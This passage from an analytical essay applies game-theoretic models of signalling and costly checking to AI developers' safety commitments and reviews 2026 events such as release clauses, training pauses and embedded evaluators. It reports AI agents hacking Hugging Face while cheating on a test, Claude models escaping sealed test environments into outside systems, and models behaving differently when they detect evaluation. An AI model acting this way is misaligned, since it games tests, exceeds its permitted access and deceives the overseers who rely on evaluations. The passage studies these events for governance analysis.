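Unravelling can also stop early because B doesn't need to be certain that a developer has been careful. Suppose B thinks that 80% of first movers have been careful, and that 40% of the careful ones can prove it. B is still 71% sure that a silent developer has been careful, so B is careful too, and racing developers lose nothing by staying silent. If 75% of the careful ones can prove it, B is only 50% sure of a silent developer, and B races (author's arithmetic). Each careful developer that publishes therefore lowers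 B's trust in those that stay silent, including careful ones that have no proof to publish.

Showing evidence must also carry no penalty for the company, but a public report reaches more people than the rival. Rosenstock points out that the same signal can mean different things to workers, competitors, customers and regulators. A company that publishes a frank account of the dangers it found and fixed may reassure a competitor but also give evidence to someone suing it. If careful companies withhold evidence for that reason, B should infer less from their silence, and racing companies can use the same excuse.

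### Paying to look

Suppose A is a racing type and B, the second mover, is a committed type. B can see A's conduct only by checking, which is always accurate but lowers its payoff by c. B therefore also has a choice. It can trust A and be careful without checking, check and copy A's conduct, or race without checking.

Suppose B checks with probability x and otherwise trusts A. Care pays A 4 either way. Racing pays A 2 if B checks, because B then races too, and 5 if B doesn't. Care is at least as good for A when

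4 ≥ 2x + 5(1 − x),

which means x ≥ 1/3. B has to check at least one time in three to deter A from racing.

Now take B's side, and let r be the chance that A races. A check makes no difference to B's choice if A has been careful. If A has raced, B gets 2 by racing in reply instead of nothing by trusting. A check is therefore worth 2r to B, and B will pay for it only if

2r > c, or r > c/2.

B would stop checking if A never raced, and A would always race if B never checked. In equilibrium, B checks with probability 1/3 and A races with probability c/2, where c is the payoff B gives up to check. If c is 0.2, A races 10% of the time and B misses two thirds of those cases. The average payoffs are then 4 for A and 3.6 for B (author's arithmetic). Lowering c reduces racing but cannot end it while c is above zero, because B will check only if A might be racing.

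The one-in-three rate depends on how tempting it is to race and how reliably a check detects racing. If A's payoff from racing against a careful rival were 10 instead of 5, B would have to check three times in four. If a check detects racing only half the time, B has to check two times in three, and if it detects racing less than a third of the time, even constant checking doesn't deter A (author's arithmetic).

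When first movers have a good reputation, B has less reason to check them, which weakens the deterrent against racing. Committed first movers are careful whether or not B checks, because racing never gives them a payoff above 3. If they make up more than 90% of first movers and a check lowers B's payoff by 0.2, the chance of finding racing is too small to justify a check. B therefore never checks, and the racing types race every time. If 25% of first movers were racing types, B would check one time in three and each racing type would race only 40% of the time (author's arithmetic).

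### Why a small cost can undo the first mover's advantage

As with noisy signals, mutual racing is an equilibrium of the checking game, because B won't check if it is sure A will race. When checking subtracts more than 2/3 from B's payoff, mutual racing is the only equilibrium (author's arithmetic).

This reasoning underlies Várdy's result that even a tiny cost of looking can remove the first mover's advantage. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends the result to many standard games, including models of firms competing on quantity or price. In the checking equilibrium, A keeps its advantage only because it sometimes races, which gives B a reason to look, and this makes the equilibrium an uncomfortable basis for trust between companies.

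The same paper finds that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. It uses solution concepts such as quantal-response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes. In the shared example, if checking lowers B's payoff by 0.02, B will still check when there is more than a 1% chance that A has raced, whether deliberately or by mistake (author's arithmetic).

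The value of commitment also depends on what B can observe. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) compares two kinds of competition. In its contests, the follower can pay to see how much effort the leader has made, but not how effective that effort was. In its tournaments, the follower can pay to see only the effectiveness. Commitment loses all its value in the contests, however small the cost of observing, but keeps all of it in the tournaments if that cost is small enough. This is because a follower that has worked out the leader's plan already knows the effort but not how effective it was.

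When AI developers check on each other, checking results may be more useful than checking budgets, because B might be able to guess how much A plans to spend on safety but not whether the work succeeded. This holds only if the result would change what B does. A B that is committed to safety would want to know the result if it cares whether A's system is dangerous, but would learn little from it if it cares only whether A intends to hold back, since success depends partly on luck.

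### Arranging in advance to be watched

B would do better if A faced a fixed chance of being seen than it does by deciding whether to check after forming a view of what A has done. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example of two firms choosing how much to produce, the leader can rely on its commitment if the follower has at least a 3/4 chance of observing it. If the chance is 2/3 or less, both firms behave as though neither could see the other. Between those values, at least one firm randomises in any equilibrium.

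The same method gives lower thresholds in the shared example. Suppose B sees A's conduct with probability p and otherwise has to guess. By the calculation for the checking game, mutual care is an equilibrium for a racing-type A when p is at least 1/3. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium when p is no more than 1/2, because A would get 4p by switching to care and gets 2 by racing. Above 1/2, only mutual care remains an equilibrium, even though A is a racing type (author's arithmetic).

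B would therefore gain by binding itself to check slightly more than half the time, whatever it expects to find. If each check reduces B's payoff by 0.2, checking this often reduces it by about 0.1 on average, leaving B with 3.9, compared with 3.6 when it decides each time whether a check is worthwhile (author's arithmetic). This works only if A can't tell in advance which of its projects B will check. Otherwise, A could be careful with those and race with the rest.

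Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer note that more information can harm the player who receives it when a rival knows about it. In their example, the follower earns 6 when everyone knows it can't see what the leader does, but only 2 when everyone knows it can, because the leader then claims most of the market. Observing safety conduct has the opposite effect, since A is more careful when it knows B is watching and both gain, but evidence about safety usually comes with other information.

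### When proof of safety reveals capability

A company may have to admit that a system has a dangerous ability in order to show that it tested for it. Even an unexplained delay can reveal information about capability. Suppose 30% of A's new models are highly capable, and A delays all of those but only 10% of the others. A rival that sees a delay can be 81% sure that A has a highly capable model. If A delayed every model for the same time, the rival would learn nothing about capability and its estimate would stay at 30% (author's arithmetic), but A would delay harmless products needlessly.

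Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, ask whether knowledge of a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous. Two states compete to build a powerful military technology. Each starts with a capability x drawn evenly from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is x − s. The chance that state i wins is

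e^(m(xᵢ − sᵢ)) / (e^(m(xᵢ − sᵢ)) + e^(m(xⱼ − sⱼ))).

The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both. Each developer values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe win at 1 − η, where η measures enmity.

The parameter m is decisiveness, or how reliably better performance wins. When m is 0, the winner is random. When m is 6, a state that cuts its safety by 0.1 against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% (author's arithmetic). Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then increases a state's chance of winning by more.

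They compare three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each state knows only its own, or both capabilities are public. Public knowledge has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader can be safe and still expect to win. States that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In their illustration, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above 6.

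In the extreme case where better performance always wins, a leader with public information chooses safety equal to its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. A state that knows only its own capability chooses safety equal to x/(1 + η), with the same maximum. These choices produce the following risks of disaster.

| Range of capability μ | Enmity η | Neither knows its own capability | Each knows only its own | Both are public |
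|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 0.9 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 1.44 | 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 31% |

(All values in the table are the author's arithmetic from the paper's formulas.)

Even in the most decisive race, openness about capability does little or no harm in two of the three rows, but it doubles the risk in the middle row, where capabilities vary widely and enmity is high. Under private knowledge, the danger comes from races between two weak states, which become rare faster as the range widens than the close races that create the danger under public knowledge. At an enmity of 0.9, a rival's safe success is worth only 0.1, barely better than a disaster. Two companies that would each prefer the other's safe success to a catastrophe may be nearer to the bottom row.

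Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War races. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted of the Soviet Union's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles rapidly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. Credible disclosure of the real gap might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, suggests that disclosure can instead intensify a race. It showed publicly that the two sides were close in space technology, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. The cases make both effects plausible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and neither separates the effect of information from other causes.

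Their results also concern capability alone. Both states choose their safety levels without seeing each other's choice, so neither can reward the other for care or punish it for cutting corners. In the pacing model of Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, openness about internal capability helps because rivals can see whether a firm has kept to the safe pace. The papers disagree less than they seem to, because knowing how strong a rival is can start a sprint when nobody can respond to conduct, but can prevent one when the same information reveals a broken agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that information would play a different role in a longer game where states can make agreements.

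A developer may not weigh these risks when deciding what to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), who argue that states keep their military capabilities secret to get better bargains, even when secrecy makes war more likely. An AI company might likewise hide its capabilities to surprise a competitor, or publish them to attract customers, whatever the effect on the race.

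### Outside evaluators as observers

An outside evaluator could tell B that A has been careful without giving B the details of A's technology. It could also keep checking after B would have lost interest. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such an evaluator is assumed to be accurate, but how much B should believe a real one depends on the terms it works under.

If A picks the tests, it can pick the ones it expects to pass, so B should discount the results for selection even when an evaluator reports them. It helps if the evaluator chooses the tests after A has fixed the version it will submit. B also needs to know how many versions A submitted and how many evaluators A approached.

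An evaluator that depends on A for its income may hesitate to report racing. B may therefore fear that the evaluator is captured, meaning that it would call A clean whatever it found. Even an independent evaluator would wrongly clear a racing developer 10% of the time. If B thinks that 20% of first movers have been careful, it acts on a clean report only if it puts the chance of capture below about 3%. If B thinks that half of them have been careful, it can tolerate a chance of up to 44% (author's arithmetic). The evaluator's independence therefore matters most for the companies that rivals consider least likely to have been careful. Paying evaluators from a common fund, on terms that don't depend on their findings, would reduce the doubt, though a company could still influence an evaluator by controlling its access.

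If A can block publication, B will see only the favourable reports, and an absent report might mean a failure, a legal dispute or a test that never took place. An evaluator that publishes on fixed dates removes that ambiguity. It can publish a verdict without the scores, which reveals less about capability to a rival. But B then has to accept the evaluator's standard of care, and two developers that disagree about what is safe may also disagree about that standard.

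B wants to know what A would have done if its model had failed a test, and even an accurate verdict may not show this. Testing a finished model shows how that model behaved, but a racing developer may have built a harmless one. An evaluator can learn more by seeing whether A delayed or changed its plans after a bad result, which requires access to A's decisions as well as its models. The verdict also covers only the systems the evaluator knew about.

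The model being tested can also make checks less reliable. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure works well when a company is hiding something an expert could understand, but badly when the overseer can't evaluate the system even with full access. Rost points to evidence that recent AI models detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently. On this account, access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training logs would not solve the problem.

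That would make errors common to every test. Suppose there is an 8% chance that a racing developer's model passes whatever the evaluators try, and that the tests' errors are otherwise independent. If 20% of first movers have been careful, B would be only 76% sure that A was careful after A's model passed all five tests. B would be almost certain if the errors were fully independent. Another 50 tests of the same kind would add practically nothing (author's arithmetic). An evaluator could still observe how long A waited, who approved the release and whether A ignored a warning, because none of that depends on how the model behaves under test.

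### Rating disclosure and incident reporting

Rost also assesses how six arrangements for overseeing AI work in practice. These include the oversight of medical devices and of statistical tools that help American courts sentence offenders, as well as the European Union's AI Act and the voluntary commitments of the leading AI laboratories. Rost asks the same six questions of each arrangement and rates each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. The question on accountability is whether outsiders can see what the overseen party did, and whether an independent body can demand an explanation and impose consequences.

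| | Sentencing tools in US courts | AI medical devices under the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| **Rost's rating for accountability** | Strained | Strong |
| **What outsiders can see** | Trade secrecy protects the method of COMPAS, the best-known tool | Public summaries of decisions |
| **Incident reporting** | No systematic way to report or investigate errors | A database of adverse events, and a duty on manufacturers to report |
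| **Consequences** | Some jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn tools | Recalls, new labels or loss of authorisation |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025. A manufacturer can look up what a competitor reported without needing the competitor's cooperation. Sentencing tools are simpler than most of these devices, and Rost says that experts could readily audit them, but nobody is required to give the experts access. The two ratings therefore differ more because of the rules than because of the technology.

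Rost describes voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable AI systems, and as the weakest institutional design of the six. The comparison can't establish whether laboratories escape oversight because their systems are hard to understand or because they wrote the commitments themselves, since the most capable systems in the sample are also the ones with young or voluntary arrangements. The ratings are one analyst's judgements, and Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test.

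When reporting is voluntary, reported incident counts can also mislead a rival. Suppose a careful developer has two safety incidents in a year and reports both, while a racing developer has ten and reports one, so that it appears to have half as many. A duty to report would reverse the ranking if it revealed more than two of the racing developer's ten incidents (author's arithmetic). Without such a duty, a company that reports its incidents fully risks looking less careful than a rival that hides them, so it has less reason to be the first to report.

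## What AI developers have done after a rival moved first

Written safety frameworks are the earliest case in which one leading AI developer took a public step on safety and its rivals soon did much the same. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company promised stricter safeguards as its models reached more dangerous levels of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set out a scorecard of current risk levels, a process for finding "unknown unknowns" and a Safety Advisory Group.

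OpenAI published its safety framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. This order fits the idea that both were responding to Anthropic, but governments were also pressing all three companies to publish frameworks. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised such frameworks. Writing one took staff time but did not slow development, so a racing type could do it as easily as a committed type. Rivals could read each framework as soon as it was published, but they couldn't see whether the company would keep to it when that required a sacrifice.

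Laws have since made such documents even weaker evidence that one company is following another. OpenAI designed its later *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of several laws, and the document serves as the framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. A rival that publishes a similar document a month later may simply be obeying the same law.

### Provisions about rivals

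In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower its own requirements in an area of risk if another developer releases a highly capable system in that area without "comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

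This is a limited release clause, because OpenAI can move towards a careless rival's level but not reach it. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a rival at 30, OpenAI could go down to 31. A rival with the same clause could not then go below 30, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stricter (author's arithmetic). Two developers with this clause therefore cannot push each other's safeguards down step by step. With many developers, though, the least careful one could set the level for all the others, subject to the condition about overall risk.

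OpenAI justifies the provision by the risk to the world rather than by its own profits, arguing that its safeguards prevent less harm once a rival has released a dangerous capability. This makes sense for misuse, because a criminal whom OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, but much less sense for the risk of OpenAI losing control of its own systems, which a rival's carelessness does not reduce.

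OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, which is the weakness of any release clause without an independent judge. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge a change, which helps a little because rivals would learn that it had lowered its safeguards and could challenge its reasons.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy already contained a similar provision, along with a more demanding promise to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026.

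A pledge to pause matters to rivals because it suggests that a developer might be careful even if nobody follows. In the earlier noisy-signal example, which had a 10% error rate, a rival followed a sign of care only if it thought that at least 18% of first movers were always-careful types. A rival that cut its estimate from 20% to 15% after reading Anthropic's new policy would start treating such signs as errors (author's arithmetic).

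The removal also showed that the pledge had bound Anthropic only weakly, since the company could withdraw it by revising its own document. But a company that had never meant to keep the pledge could have left it in place and broken it quietly. By withdrawing it openly, Anthropic at least told its rivals in advance that they could no longer rely on it.

Either type of developer might stop promising to pause, a committed one because it doubts that others would pause too, and a racing one because its lead has become more valuable. OpenAI's provision came after Anthropic's provision of 2024 and before Anthropic's retreat, but the dates alone cannot show that either company was reacting to the other.

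### Two companies pause in one summer

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, and OpenAI later shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. These steps look closer to care as the formal models define it than publishing a framework does, because a pause delays development.

Each company also had security incidents of its own. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had got into other organisations' systems.

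A developer whose agents have escaped has a reason to pause regardless of what its rivals do. Suppose an unrepaired fault lowers the payoff from racing by 4 in the shared example. Against a careful rival, even a racing type would get 1 from racing and 4 from care. Against a racing rival, it would get −2 from racing and 0 from care. It would therefore be careful in both cases until it repaired the fault, then return to racing (author's arithmetic). Two such pauses in the same summer are weak evidence that one company followed the other or that either is a committed type.

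A pause would be better evidence that a developer was following its rival if the developer had suffered no incident, or if it had promised to extend the pause for as long as its rival held back.

### Words in September

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which meant slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

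Like the remarks at Davos, the endorsements required almost no sacrifice, and a developer of either type could have made them. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. If so, a leading company might welcome a slower pace for reasons unrelated to safety.

In a more specific part of the exchange, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, and Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Anyone could later check whether the two companies had kept these promises. This is the best-documented case so far of one AI developer making a move on safety and another responding to it.

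Neither developer slowed down in this case, though. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says AI companies present external evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing development. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, calls embedded evaluators the first step towards pacing. In terms of Kydd's model, this was a low-stakes opening round, in which racing types lose little by behaving like committed ones.

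### What Anthropic did

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A rival interested in Anthropic's intentions would learn more from the terms of the arrangement than from the size of the investment. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

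Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, another Reuters story, carried by The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

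These details come from unnamed people, and both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

On 15 October, 33 days after Altman's promise, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. NDTV also reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined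 redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what it had to leave out. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

This arrangement makes it somewhat harder for Anthropic to break its promises. If it does, six outsiders may find out, and they can publish over its objections. That mainly hurts a company with something to hide. The access still depends on Anthropic's consent. UA.News reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, but those inspectors have legal authority.

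Amodei's statement about editorial control also applies to only some of Anthropic's evaluators. The company is setting up three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Middle-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic defends its control over new partners' reports as a temporary measure while those partners learn how its models operate. Rivals can't yet tell whether evaluators will move to a higher tier.

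### What OpenAI did

OpenAI responded on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise and 32 days after Anthropic's announcement about METR. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic on access, so the terms of access matter more than the number of assessors.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards in training, tests and internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms from OpenAI and the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail and states that its access is "not comparable" to that of employees.

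| Evaluator and company | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk assessment teams see them | Its own findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months on selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Two reports. It can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
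| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with METR setting priorities within that run, and a planned test of monitoring | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests and a handful of models | Its own report, after redactions, but no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

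These terms fall short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

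Tomek Korbak went further, calling Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI later fired him and two other employees working on safety. He is therefore not a neutral witness, but the published terms confirm that the access fell short of the promise. They do not show why. OpenAI may have wanted to retreat from the promise, or it may have started with narrow access that it intends to widen. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

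Mowshowitz also judges that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment, though he welcomes the credible partners and valuable investigations, which nobody had forced OpenAI to accept. Another benchmark is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper that GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published nine days after Altman's pledge. It recommends that assessments be continuous and that evaluators report in detail at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate disputes. OpenAI's pilots last six weeks and four months, so they are not continuous. But Apollo will publish two reports in connection with a four-month pilot, and Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

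The most important restriction for a rival may be the one on Transluce's results for internal-only models. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, restraint fails when companies can build up a lead in secret for too long before a release. Transluce will see at least one unreleased model and give its full findings to the board committee, but Anthropic and Google will learn only about models that OpenAI has already released. They might learn more from METR's work on the large training run, depending on how much OpenAI redacts.

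METR now works with both companies, so it is closer than anyone else to being the judge that a release clause needs, but its present agreements give it no power to judge one company's conduct against the other's. The Reuters story on publication rights also reports that the companies had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets but make a shared judge much harder to find.

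### Was OpenAI following Anthropic?

Anthropic made a pledge, OpenAI matched it in words, Anthropic gave METR access, and OpenAI then brought in four assessors. Anthropic appears to have moved first, but that depends partly on where the sequence is taken to start, because both companies were extending earlier work with outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments of its models ten months before the pledges. Anthropic had worked with METR on reviews of its risk reports over the previous year. METR and Redwood Research had also documented the Hugging Face attack before either company installed its embedded evaluators.

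They were also under much the same pressure. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public before Altman made his promise. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an industry-wide investigation of AI laboratories. In late September, both companies signed an accord at the White House that included independent auditing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week that the outlet covered the November announcement, and that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

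The lawsuit is very unlikely to have prompted the agreements, because OpenAI had been negotiating them since at least early October and Transluce had dated its own announcement 13 November. OpenAI may still have known that the suit was coming and chosen its timing with that in mind.

OpenAI wrote that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord, which shows that the accord was one reason but not that it was the deciding one. ITPro quotes this sentence but goes further, concluding that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, "as OpenAI admits".

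How strongly the sequence suggests that OpenAI was following Anthropic depends on how likely OpenAI was to act the same way regardless. Suppose OpenAI had a 90% chance of bringing in evaluators by mid-November if it was following Anthropic, and a 60% chance if it wasn't, because of the attack, the accord and the public alarm. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then be only 60% sure that OpenAI was following. A rarer action, with a 50% chance if OpenAI was following and a 5% chance if it wasn't, would make the same person 91% sure (author's arithmetic, with invented probabilities). Halting a successful training run after Anthropic had halted one would be an example of such an action.

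Altman's phrase "employee-like access" was probably a response to Anthropic. The dates do not establish this, but the phrase closely matches Anthropic's proposal, and a general wish to look responsible after an attack would not by itself have produced it. By November, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI was presenting its assessors as a way of meeting the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The pledge seems to have come from the rivalry with Anthropic, but the narrower programme owes at least something to the accord, a joint commitment by six companies.

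Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the accord, but by early December only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have named embedded evaluators, so the accord alone doesn't explain why OpenAI acted when it did. Unlike those four companies, OpenAI had promised to match Anthropic, and its agents had carried out the summer's most notorious attack. With so few companies, nobody can separate the effects of the promise and the attack.

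Google DeepMind had chosen a different approach before the September pledges. In late August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmark results for proprietary models. The announcement came before Amodei's call, so it was neither a partial response nor a failure to follow. Such a test could give rivals more reliable scores without outsiders entering the company's offices, but rivals would learn less from it than from an embedded team about what managers do after a model gets a bad score.

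OpenAI copied only part of the first mover's care, whereas a committed second mover in the shared example copies all of it. Models with only two actions cannot represent partial copying, but it can be treated as a case of noisy observation. Suppose a committed company would offer terms as narrow as OpenAI's 40% of the time, because of real worries about trade secrets, and a racing company would do so 80% of the time. A rival that had been 50% sure of OpenAI's commitment should then become 33% sure. If the two chances were 40% and 50%, its trust would fall only to 44% (author's arithmetic). Nobody knows the real figures, so rivals could read the November terms quite differently. Whether OpenAI keeps the restrictions after the pilots should be more revealing, since a company that merely wanted to start carefully would then have less reason to keep them.

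### The White House accord

The accord was not a response to a single first mover. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord also provides for scrutiny by company boards. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing, and stressed that the public needed to be confident the technology works as intended.

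When developers sign jointly, none of them has to go first and risk being alone, as one must when they move in sequence. But auditing carried little risk anyway. A company that hires an auditor while its rivals do not will pay some fees and suffer some embarrassment, but it can keep developing at full speed, so even developers that completely distrusted each other could sign.

Because the accord is voluntary, a company that breaks it would face mainly political consequences. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to turn it into binding regulation. The prospect of regulation may make compliance more likely, and it gives each company a reason to care whether the others comply, since one company's failure could bring regulation for all six. It also makes compliance poor evidence that a company is committed to safety, because a racing company that feared regulation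 would hire an auditor too.

The companies had not finished carrying out the accord when administration officials met them on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to have its own safety monitoring team and an outside auditor in place by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each is to announce a process for internal controls that keep models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore brought in evaluators before the deadline for auditors, though an embedded evaluator may not count as an outside auditor.

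None of these milestones requires a company to slow development. If all six companies meet them, rivals will have more reason to believe each other's safety reports, but they will still have no promise of restraint to check those reports against.

### The slowdown that did not spread

Amodei's larger proposal was to slow down, and the endorsements have had little visible effect on the pace of development. Google is the clearest example. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that "being at the frontier is priority zero". Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports the interview and notes that Google had released four new versions of its Gemini models in recent months. Kavukcuoglu said AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that Google would keep people in charge of the process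 because of concerns about losing control.

Kavukcuoglu replaced Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, and Hassabis spoke in favour of pacing in September. A rival that took his words as a forecast of the company's conduct would have been relying on someone who no longer ran it. This is a simple case of the type-shift problem. The problem also applies to what Hassabis said at Davos in January, when he still ran the company, because his assurances could not bind his successor. A change of leader need not change a company's preferences, however, and Google might have released the same models under Hassabis.

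In July, Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its 2026 spending guidance for AI infrastructure and related projects from $190 billion to around $205 billion. The increase came before Amodei's call, so it was not a response to it. Data centres planned months earlier are also weak evidence of how Google would respond if a rival actually slowed down.

Google had also not seen a lasting slowdown that it could copy. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development significantly. The report had raised concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that could build more powerful AI by itself. Anthropic moved first on outside evaluators, but its summer pauses were temporary, and Amodei's call for pacing was a proposal for companies to act together. The absence of followers therefore doesn't test the prediction that a committed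 rival will follow once it sees a first mover hold back. It does fit the prediction that a committed developer will not go first when it has too little trust in the developers that would have to follow.

Developers' responses to a rival's first move fit a prisoner's dilemma as well as they fit an assurance game. Embedded evaluators may eventually help to tell the two apart, if they publish enough about current internal models for one company to see that another is holding back. As of early December they had not had the chance, because METR had been inside Anthropic for less than two months and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI were due to begin that month.
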